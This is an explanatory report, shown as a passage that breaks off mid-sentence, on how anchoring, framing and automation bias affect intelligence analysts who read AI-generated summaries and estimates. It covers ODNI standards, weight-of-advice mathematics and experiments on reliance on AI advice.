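# Anchoring, Framing and Automation Bias in Intelligence Analysts Who Use AI-Generated Analysis

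## How intelligence analysts work and where AI-written text reaches them

Intelligence analysts turn collected information, such as satellite images, intercepted messages, agents' reports and foreign news, into written judgements for policymakers and military commanders. Some of the material they read now comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write answers to prompts. An LLM can summarise a stack of reports, offer an estimate, explain it, or draft the whole assessment. AI-generated analysis refers to all such text.

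Psychologists have described three ways in which AI-written text could mislead an analyst. Anchoring occurs when a value seen earlier shifts a later estimate by more than its worth as evidence justifies. Framing occurs when the wording of the facts, or the choice of which true facts to include and stress, changes a judgement. Automation bias occurs when people rely on an automated output instead of searching and checking for themselves, and so adopt its errors. Most experiments on these effects have studied lay people or members of other professions. How far their results apply to analysts depends partly on how closely the experimental tasks resemble analysts' daily work.

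### From a question to a finished assessment

In an invented example, a defence minister asks whether country A will attack its neighbour, country B, in the next three months. The analyst who covers country A has about sixty reports that might be relevant: images of tanks near the border, intercepted orders to two brigades, a diplomat's account of a dinner conversation, reports from a source in A's defence ministry who has been right about half the time, and many local news articles. The analyst first decides which to read closely and which to leave, a step analysts call triage, and sends some out for translation. The analyst then reads the chosen reports and judges how far to trust each source.

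Analysts form hypotheses as they read, often after the first few reports. A may be preparing an attack, holding an exercise, or massing troops to pressure B into a concession. The analyst weighs these hypotheses against each other, estimates the probability of an attack, and decides how confident to be in that judgement given the evidence. The analyst then writes a short draft that begins with the main judgement.

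Colleagues in the same agency and in others who cover country B, A's economy or A's missile forces then read the draft and propose changes or object. This step, called coordination, can lead to softer wording, a different probability or a recorded disagreement. Managers and editors review the sourcing, argument and language before the assessment goes to the minister. In practice the steps overlap, and the analyst may have to return to the raw reports to answer a reviewer's question.

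### The US analytic standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 members of the US intelligence community and sets common rules for their analysis. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which oblige analysts to:

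- describe the quality and credibility of their sources
- express and explain uncertainty
- separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements
- assess plausible alternative hypotheses
- address what matters to the customer
- argue clearly and logically
- explain how a judgement changes or continues earlier ones
- make accurate judgements, including difficult ones
- use visual material where it helps

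In its standard on objectivity, ODNI tells analysts to use methods that reveal and reduce bias, and to be "alert to influence by existing analytic positions or judgments". ODNI adopted that wording years before LLMs could draft an assessment, but it fits AI drafts reasonably well, because a draft becomes an existing position once the analyst has read it.

The rule on uncertainty matters most for measuring any of the three effects. Analysts state probability in estimative language, a fixed set of words, each tied to a range:

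| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in a judgement is separate from the likelihood of the event. It depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The analyst in the example might write "Country A is unlikely to attack country B in the next three months", followed by "We have moderate confidence in this judgement because our best source has no access to the general staff." The directive has no numerical scale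 for confidence.

The ranges are wide, so an analyst's choice of word is a poor measure of how far their estimate has moved. An analyst who moves from 57% to 78% after reading an AI estimate still writes "likely", while one who moves from 54% to 56% switches to a different word. Anyone who wants to detect a shift in judgement therefore has to ask analysts for numbers.

ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, among other things to require annual training in the standards. The intelligence community's public page, *IC Analytic Standards*, gives June 2023 as the date of the latest approval, and there is no public sign of an amendment in 2025 or 2026. According to the same page, ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products against the standards, surveys thousands of analysts and managers each year, and interviews hundreds of senior customers. A reviewer who sees only the finished product cannot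 tell whether its author reached the judgement before or after reading someone else's.

### Heuer and structured techniques

Concern about bias in intelligence analysts long predates AI. Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, described these biases in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He argued that people see what they expect to see, and that first impressions form quickly from little evidence and then persist because people fit new information into them. He also argued that knowing about a bias does not remove it, just as knowing about an optical illusion does not make it go away. More information may not help either. Heuer described an experiment in which experienced horse-race handicappers received 5, then 10, 20 and 40 items of data about each race. Their predictions did not improve, but their confidence rose steadily.

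Heuer gives the example of an analyst who takes over a subject and, when updating a predecessor's estimate, may stay too close to the old figure. An analyst working from an AI draft is in a similar position. Heuer drew mostly on laboratory studies of people who were not analysts, so his book is better read as hypotheses about analysts than as a measurement of them.

Heuer's remedy was to get the reasoning out of the analyst's head and onto paper. Written procedures for doing so are known as structured analytic techniques, and the best known is Heuer's own Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists all reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues, then lists the evidence, and enters both in a matrix. For each item the analyst asks whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. A small matrix for country A might look like this:

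| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Pressure on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks have moved to the border | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Field hospitals have received blood supplies | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Officers' summer leave goes ahead | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
| A's diplomats have presented new demands | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |

The tanks are the most dramatic item, but they don't help the analyst choose between hypotheses because they fit all of them. Heuer used the term "diagnosticity" for how well an item of evidence separates some hypotheses from others. The analyst works across the rows to find the diagnostic items, then down the columns to try to reject hypotheses. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks highest, which reverses the usual habit of picking a favourite and collecting support for it. Next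 the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on one or two items that might be wrong or planted (here, the blood supplies), reports the likelihood of all the hypotheses, and names future events that would change the assessment. Whether the procedure reduces bias is contested. Its result also depends on which hypotheses and evidence go into the matrix, and an LLM can now supply both.

### How a large language model produces a summary

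An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model uses the instructions, the reports, and any part of the summary already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. This choice often involves some chance, so the same reports and instructions can produce different summaries. The model's skill comes from training, first on predicting the next token across a very large body of text, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. If an archive is too large to fit into the prompt, a search program first picks the passages that look relevant, and the model works from those alone.

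Suppose the sixty reports on country A run to 40,000 words and the analyst asks an LLM for a 400-word summary. The LLM has to leave out most of the material, possibly including the line about officers' leave. It may compress three reports from sources of very different reliability into "multiple sources indicate". It may also reword the diplomat's "I wouldn't rule it out" as "A may attack" or "an attack remains possible", which do not sound quite the same. The word "likely" in the summary does not necessarily mean 55–80% unless someone has instructed the LLM to use the official scale and checked that it does.

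Human summarisers also select, compress and reword, but an analyst who writes a summary has read the reports and may remember the line about leave when it starts to matter. When an LLM writes the summary, it's possible that nobody has read the reports. Linking each sentence to its source makes checking easier, but somebody still has to follow the links.

### Where AI text now enters

The fullest public account of the CIA's plans for AI comes from its deputy director, Michael Ellis, who spoke on 9 April 2026 at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms in the coming years. They would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts against tradecraft standards, sort incoming material and flag trends. "It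 won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. Under the plan, officers would within a decade manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Government Executive's slightly longer version of the same article, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), adds that humans would stay involved.

These statements are in some tension. Key judgements are the conclusions of an assessment, the part a busy minister reads. A tool that drafts them produces at least a first version of the analysis, which the analyst then decides whether to keep.

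Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that it had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. News outlets differ on how much the AI did. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human took part, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous". Defense One, whose staff covered the speech, says only that the agency used AI to generate the report, and gives no details of its subject or of any checks. This weaker claim is safer to rely on. The outlets also differ on timing, with Semafor reporting that the AI co-workers will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

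Other uses of AI are further along. The Decoder lists translation and data processing among the areas that the 300 projects covered. In 2024, the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the US agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-built LLM tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps, already circulates products that no person has worked on. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, NGA's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a border around each product that reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and a matrix that shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. In a separate announcement, NGA said it was preparing to roll out generative AI because it receives more data than its analysts can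 process.

In a speech on 30 June, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" and said that waiting for a risk-free approach was not an option. He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow". He did not describe the tools that analysts use or how the agency tests them.

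Set against the case of country A, these uses reach the analyst at five points:

| Stage | What the AI writes | What the analyst may then skip |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A ranking of reports, or a note on a trend | Opening the low-ranked reports |
| Translation | An English version of a foreign text | Asking what an ambiguous phrase meant in the original |
| Summary | A digest of many reports | Reading the reports |
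| Draft judgement | A conclusion, perhaps with a probability | Forming an estimate before seeing another |
| Critique | Comments on the analyst's own draft | A second look at faults on which the AI did not comment |

Only the critique necessarily starts from something the analyst has already written. At the other four points the AI text can arrive first.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, makes staff responsible for any analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to review, challenge and reject its output. Recipients must be told, for instance through a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. The directive also directs agencies to prevent, identify and mitigate "unintended bias" in AI, but refers them to Directive 203 for analytic bias. An ODNI standard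 from December 2024, reported by Federal News Network, covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems when they use open sources.

It is unclear how much of Directive 505 will last. ODNI built it on NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum in June 2026. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list, still includes both directives, with a notice that the policies are under review. Even in full force, the rules on watermarks and citation are meant for the reader of a product. The minister can learn from a label that AI contributed to the assessment of country A, but not whether the analyst had made their own estimate before seeing the AI's.

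## When moving towards an AI's answer counts as a bias

Suppose the analyst who covers country A puts the probability of an attack at 40%, reads an AI-generated assessment that puts it at 70%, and settles on 61%. In estimative language, the judgement has gone from "unlikely" to "likely". The AI clearly influenced the analyst, but that isn't necessarily bias, because good advice should change people's minds.

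There are two ways to show that moving towards an AI's answer is a bias. Under the accuracy test, analysts are biased if they move further towards the answer than its accuracy warrants. Under the relevance test, they are biased if they move because of something that is not evidence about the question, such as an arbitrary number on the page or a change in wording from "a 30% chance that A will not attack" to the equivalent "a 70% chance that A will attack".

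The relevance test is easier to run. An experimenter shows different arbitrary numbers to two random groups and compares their average estimates. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes a classic demonstration in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%. We can tell that the wheel should not have affected the estimates without knowing how good the participants were at geography.

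An AI's estimate usually contains some information. Deciding whether an analyst gave it too much weight requires measuring the weight the analyst gave it and working out what that weight should have been.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists usually measure the weight with a judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge covers:

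weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A judge who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it outright has a weight of 1. The analyst in the example has a weight of (61 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.70. The measure becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had answered 42% and the analyst had moved to 45%, the weight would be 2.5. Researchers often replace values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, which hides the fact that some people moved past the advice or away from it.

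*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards an adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. When a person and their adviser are equally accurate and work independently, the person does best to move 50% of the way, so people in these experiments mostly moved too little. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. The finding may therefore apply less to AI drafts, because an LLM can supply a page of fluent reasons with its estimate.

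The label on the advice also matters. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' guesses, and 0.30 when they read that it was the average of those guesses. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so the word "algorithm" arguably fails the relevance test. Yet the word moved people closer to the true answer, 164 pounds, so a shift made for a poor reason can still improve an estimate.

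### The weight that minimises error

The 50% benchmark holds only for equally accurate estimates. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Bates and Granger worked out the general case in 1969, and the teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* set out the proof. Let the analyst's error be e₁ and the AI's error e₂. If the analyst puts weight w on the AI, the error of the combined estimate is

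(1 − w)e₁ + we₂

Let h and a be the standard deviations of the analyst's and the AI's errors, and c their covariance, which is the correlation between the errors multiplied by h and a. If both errors average zero, the variance of the combined error is

V = (1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)c

To find the lowest point, set the derivative with respect to w to zero:

−2(1 − w)h² + 2wa² + 2(1 − 2w)c = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives w(h² + a² − 2c) = h² − c, and therefore

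w = (h² − c) / (h² + a² − 2c)

Suppose the analyst's estimates are typically off by 20 points (h = 20), the AI's by 15 (a = 15), and the errors are independent (c = 0). Then the best weight on the AI's estimate is w = 400/625 = 0.64, and the combined error is 12 points, smaller than either error alone. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because the analyst formed a view from an AI summary or because both relied on the same source in A's defence ministry, then c = 0.6 × 20 × 15 = 180. The best weight rises to 220/265 = 0.83, and the combined error rises to 14.7 points.

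| Weight on the AI | Combined error, independent errors | Combined error, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.35 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| 0.50 | 12.5 | 15.7 |
| 0.64 | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| 0.70 | 12.1 | 14.9 |
| 0.83 | 12.9 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The AI alone is off by 15 points. An independent analyst reduces that error by 3 points, but an analyst whose view already derives from the AI reduces it by only 0.3. At a correlation of 0.75, the best weight on the AI's estimate is exactly 1 and the analyst adds nothing. A high weight of advice may therefore be the right response when the analyst's first estimate was never independent. The damage in that case came earlier, when the analyst read the AI's text before thinking the question through.

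The formula assumes that neither the analyst nor the AI errs in one direction on average. If the AI overstates the probability of attacks by ten points on average, the analyst should subtract ten points from its estimate before weighting it. The formula also assumes that h, a and c are known, but in practice people have to estimate them from past cases. Suppose an agency had twelve past cases and could observe every error directly. With the independent errors above, the standard error of its estimated weight would still be about 0.14, as large as the difference between 0.50 and 0.64. With real forecasts the estimate would be less precise, because the agency only sees whether the attack happened.

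Forecasters have faced this problem for decades. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) recounts that simple combinations have repeatedly beaten sophisticated ones in practice, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) attributes this partly to uncertainty about the weights, which adds error to the combined forecast. Averaging their own estimate with the AI's is a reasonable choice for analysts who have no good record of the AI's accuracy. In the table, a weight of 0.50 loses half a point if the errors are independent and one point if they are correlated.

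A weighted average can also be the wrong way to combine two probabilities. Suppose the analyst and the AI both start from even odds, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that would justify 70% on its own. Together the two pieces justify about 84%, so an analyst who moves past the AI's figure hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Why one case cannot show bias

The analyst who moved from 40% to 61% gave the AI a weight of 0.70. That weight is slightly too high if the analyst's and the AI's errors are independent and too low if their correlation is 0.6, but a single case isn't enough to estimate the correlation. Even if the errors were independent, the extra weight would add only 0.1 points to the typical error.

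Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much in judging an estimate. If A does not attack, an estimate of 61% may still have been good, because events with that probability fail to happen 39% of the time. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, make the same point about a person who takes an umbrella because of a forecast when it then doesn't rain. They argue that researchers should compare a decision with the best one the person could have made with the information they had, not with what happened.

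The analyst may also have learned new evidence from the AI's text. If the text mentioned the report of blood supplies at the field hospitals, and the analyst had missed that report, then the 40% estimate was out of date and part of the move to 61% would be a response to the report.

The accuracy test therefore needs many cases, each with a first estimate, the AI's estimate, a final estimate and an outcome. The relevance test needs a comparison between analysts who saw the same evidence with different irrelevant features. A supervisor cannot apply either test by looking at one analyst's change of mind.

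### Rastogi and Collins on anchoring

Researchers disagree about what counts as bias even when they have plenty of data. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They concluded that the participants had anchored on an AI's answers. Collins objects that the participants were sensibly following what they had reason to think was a better adviser.

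In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as past failures and weekly hours of study. They practised on 15 students, and after each guess they saw the right answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the practice cases to match, but its accuracy on new cases was 66.5%. The researchers wrote that they stated a high figure to "induce anchoring bias".

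The participants then judged 36 more students, this time seeing the AI's prediction for each. The researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions, which left it right 58% of the time. They also varied the time for each answer between 10 and 25 seconds. On the reversed cases, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by agreement with the AI, so they concluded that extra time reduces anchoring. They estimated that each extra second raised disagreement by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

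The second experiment had 479 participants, who each judged 40 students. This time the researchers trained the AI without three useful facts that the participants could see. The AI was right 60% of the time, but participants again heard that it was 85% accurate. One group worked without the AI, and four worked with it under different time rules. The last column below covers cases where the AI was wrong and its internal confidence was low.

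| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, AI wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds per case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if it was unsure and 10 if not | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence on display | 61.9% | 43.8% |

When the AI was wrong, it led people to wrong answers on cases they would have got right by themselves. Rastogi and colleagues attributed this harm to anchoring bias. The fourth group had 25 seconds on these cases, the same as the group without AI, so a lack of time doesn't explain the errors.

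Collins points out that the participants had been told the AI was right 85% of the time and had watched it perform at that level. They could have avoided the losses when it was wrong only by ignoring it, which would also have meant giving up the gains when it was right. Those gains roughly offset the losses, since overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups. Collins also notes that yes-or-no answers can't distinguish people who start from the AI's answer and adjust too little from people who defer unless they see a clear reason not to.

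A rough calculation supports the objection. It assumes that a participant working alone is right 62% of the time, and that the participant's errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI were right 85% of the time, the figure the researchers supplied, it would be right in about 78% of the cases where the two disagree. At its real accuracy of 60%, it would be right in about 48% of them. Siding with the AI was therefore a bad policy only because the supplied figure was false.

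Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring in a way that fits the accuracy test. In their mathematical model, a person combines the facts of the case, the AI's prediction and prior expectations. Anchoring means giving the AI's prediction more weight than the laws of probability allow. But people also agree with the AI more when they weigh its prediction correctly and believe it to be very accurate, and the experiments gave them grounds to believe that. The result on time is similarly ambiguous, because people with 25 seconds can form a better view of their own, which lowers h in the formula and therefore the best weight to give the AI.

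Collins therefore has the stronger argument about the word "bias". The experiments did not pass the accuracy test and did not include the relevance test. But the harm in cases where the AI was wrong was real, and an intelligence agency could easily reproduce it. An analyst who hears that a model scored 85% on a benchmark, and then uses it on a country where it does much worse, is in the same position as Rastogi's participants. Training that analyst to resist anchoring would not fix the problem, which is the wrong accuracy figure.

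Much of the research has the same weakness. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but in only 10 of those 39 did they give participants enough information to work out the best response in at least one condition. A common fault was to tell participants the AI had one accuracy rate and then show them an AI that performed at another.

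*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a version of the accuracy test for yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues measure how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. A person who does so more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information over-relies on the AI, and one who does so less often under-relies. Someone can also side with the AI at the right rate but on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues count the resulting loss separately, because it comes from failing to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

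### Under-reliance and algorithm aversion

Moving too little towards the AI's answer is also a mistake. If the analyst's and the AI's errors are independent, the formula gives a combined error of 14 points for a weight of 0.35 on the AI's answer, when 12 was possible. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

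The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even over a human forecaster who did worse. Participants who had not seen the mistakes either preferred the algorithm or had no preference. The finding therefore doesn't show a general dislike of algorithms, though Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cite it that way.

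People who like algorithms can still use them too little. In another of Logg's experiments, 671 people received advice either from one earlier participant or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314. The best weight to give the advice was 0.5 for the single participant and close to 1 for the algorithm. People gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34. They moved more towards the algorithm's advice, but fell further short of the best weight for it.

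Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees or contractors, against 301 lay people. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, one of them on whether Britain would formally begin to leave the EU by July 2017. They then saw advice that the researchers attributed either to other people or to an algorithm. The lay people gave the advice more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted it in both cases. Among participants told that the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's.

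This forecasting task is closer to intelligence work than the student-grade task, and its results are evidence against over-reliance. But it included only three forecasts, and the advice on one was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The advice was also only a number with a one-line label. Professionals who discount that may respond differently to a well-argued draft from an LLM.

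Collins thinks people generally give algorithms too little weight, and reanalysed data from a later Dietvorst experiment to support this view. Participants who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate on average. Collins's argument depends on the model being better than the person, as it often is in statistical tasks with plenty of past data. An agency would have to find out whether an LLM forecasts country A's intentions better than the analyst who covers the country.

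Military researchers have begun to study both errors together. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. In their experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, received advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. They counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion.

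The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public, and Kahn and colleagues concluded that their trust was better calibrated. The lower rate is weak evidence for that, because people who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. Stronger evidence is that the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when testing was described as still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The public hardly responded to the information about testing. The cadets did well on the relevance test, since an adviser's test record is evidence of its accuracy and the label "AI" by itself is not.

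## Anchoring on an AI's first estimate

Suppose the analyst who covers country A opens an AI draft before reading any of the sixty reports, and its first line gives a 70% probability of an attack. After reading the reports, the analyst settles on 55%, but would have settled on 40% without the draft. Anchoring is the part of that 15-point difference that isn't justified by the evidence the AI's estimate provides.

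Tversky and Kahneman, who ran the rigged-wheel experiment, described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) as the result of a mental shortcut. People who have to estimate a number often start from a relevant value they already have and adjust it. Tversky and Kahneman thought this usually works well but leads to systematic and predictable errors.

Later experiments have confirmed the effect many times. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for journals' preference for positive findings. The results varied widely. The effect was smaller or absent when the number came from a random source, when people saw it only in passing, and when they had an incentive to be accurate. An AI's estimate at the top of a draft is neither random nor seen only in passing, so it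 may well influence analysts more than a random number would, and some of that extra influence will be justified.

### Two explanations and what they predict

One explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment. The analyst starts at 70%, finds it too high, and moves down until the figure seems plausible. If anything between 35% and 60% seems plausible, the analyst stops near 60%, while a colleague who started from 20% stops near 35%. Both read the evidence the same way but stopped adjusting at different points, so more time and effort should bring their estimates closer together.

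The other explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. When the analyst considers whether the probability could be 70%, evidence that fits comes to mind, such as the blood supplies at the field hospitals and the diplomats' new demands. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) says this information is then more likely to become the basis of the estimate. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) suggests that an anchor also makes conflicting features harder to recall, which here would include the report that officers' leave is going ahead. On this view, extra time may not help, because the analyst would spend it on a lopsided selection of the evidence. Analysts who saw different anchors should also disagree about which reports matter most.

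Neither explanation has held up well. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four studies with 898 people and could not confirm that less time leads to more anchoring. The anchoring effect disappeared in two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options instead of typed numbers. They recommend discarding the current version of the adjustment model, though they still think some model of that kind is the most promising. For selective recall, FORRT's replication database entry *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* lists only one attempt to repeat one of the studies behind the explanation, and that attempt failed. The existence of anchoring is better established than its cause, so an agency cannot assume that giving analysts more time will reduce it.

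Anchors can also change how confident people are. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment with 732 participants in which anchors affected the spread and skew of people's beliefs as well as the average. An AI's estimate of 70% might therefore alter the range of probabilities an analyst considers possible, even if it hardly moves the analyst's best estimate.

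### The anchoring index

Psychologists often measure anchoring by showing a high number to one random group and a low number to another. The anchoring index is the difference between the groups' estimates as a share of the difference between the anchors:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after high anchor − mean after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the rigged wheel, using the typical estimate in each group, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36.

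Suppose researchers give each analyst the same reports on country A and one of two AI drafts, chosen at random. One draft puts the probability of an attack at 20% and the other at 80%. Estimates average 38% among analysts who read the 20% draft and 56% among those who read the 80% draft. The anchoring index is (56 − 38) / (80 − 20) = 0.30.

This does not show that the analysts were biased, because they didn't know that the researchers had picked the AI's estimates at random. Suppose each of them would have said about 46% without the AI and sensibly gave its estimate a weight of 0.30. Their final estimates would then be 0.7 × 46 + 0.3 × 20 = 38% and 0.7 × 46 + 0.3 × 80 = 56%. The index is the same measure as the average weight of advice. An index of 0.30 would even suggest that they used the AI too little, since the benchmark for equally accurate and independent estimates is 0.50.

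The index measures bias only if readers believe that the number is uninformative. Researchers can tell one group of readers that a random generator produced the number and another group that a reliable model did. If the index is 0.10 with the first label and 0.30 with the second, at least 0.10 of the 0.30 is anchoring, and the other 0.20 may be a reasonable response to advice. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) used this design to test for anchoring in LLMs, by pairing identical numbers with the two labels. The same design would work with analysts.

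It also helps to include a group that sees no number, because the index alone cannot show whether both anchors had an effect. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes a 1995 experiment in which Jacowitz and Kahneman asked for an estimate in miles. The median was 800 among people who saw no anchor, 300 among those who first compared the answer with a low number, and 1,500 among those who first compared it with a high one, so both anchors had an effect.

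### The pathology experiment

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied professionals who used a real AI system. The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a routine task that helps determine whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing.

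The participants first judged the images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate, a display of the cells it had detected and example images to explain the estimate. The AI was an image-recognition system, not an LLM. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second limit each.

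Rosbach and colleagues then used a regression to predict each final estimate from the participant's earlier estimate and the AI's. Across all the images, the earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The results with and without the time limit were:

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
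| Weight on own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Right answers that participants changed to match a wrong AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

To count changed answers, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. Participants moved their estimates across that threshold to the AI's side 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a new one in 38, even though their average error fell. The 38 new mistakes are 7% of all 560 estimates. That percentage understates the risk from wrong advice because the 560 include many cases in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start.

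More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-level scale of experience, a difference of 0.18 between people with under five years of experience and people with over fifteen. Reliance was also 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. It was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the AI-assisted estimate, but cause and effect are hard to separate because agreeing with the AI may have made people more confident.

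Rosbach and colleagues call the weight of 0.44 a moderate anchoring effect. But they count any systematic shift towards the AI as anchoring, and 0.44 is below the 0.50 benchmark. They also found a smaller shift on images where the AI's estimate was worse than the participant's own. This is also weak evidence of bias, because participants could not know for certain which images those were.

The weight itself may also be too high, because no group judged the images a second time without the AI. People who repeat a visual estimate two weeks later rarely give exactly the same answer. Suppose that a pathologist ignores the AI completely. Let r be the standard deviation of the pathologist's readings of one image around their usual view of it, a the typical gap between the AI's estimate and that view, and s the variation between images. If these sources of variation are independent, the regression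 will still give the AI a weight of

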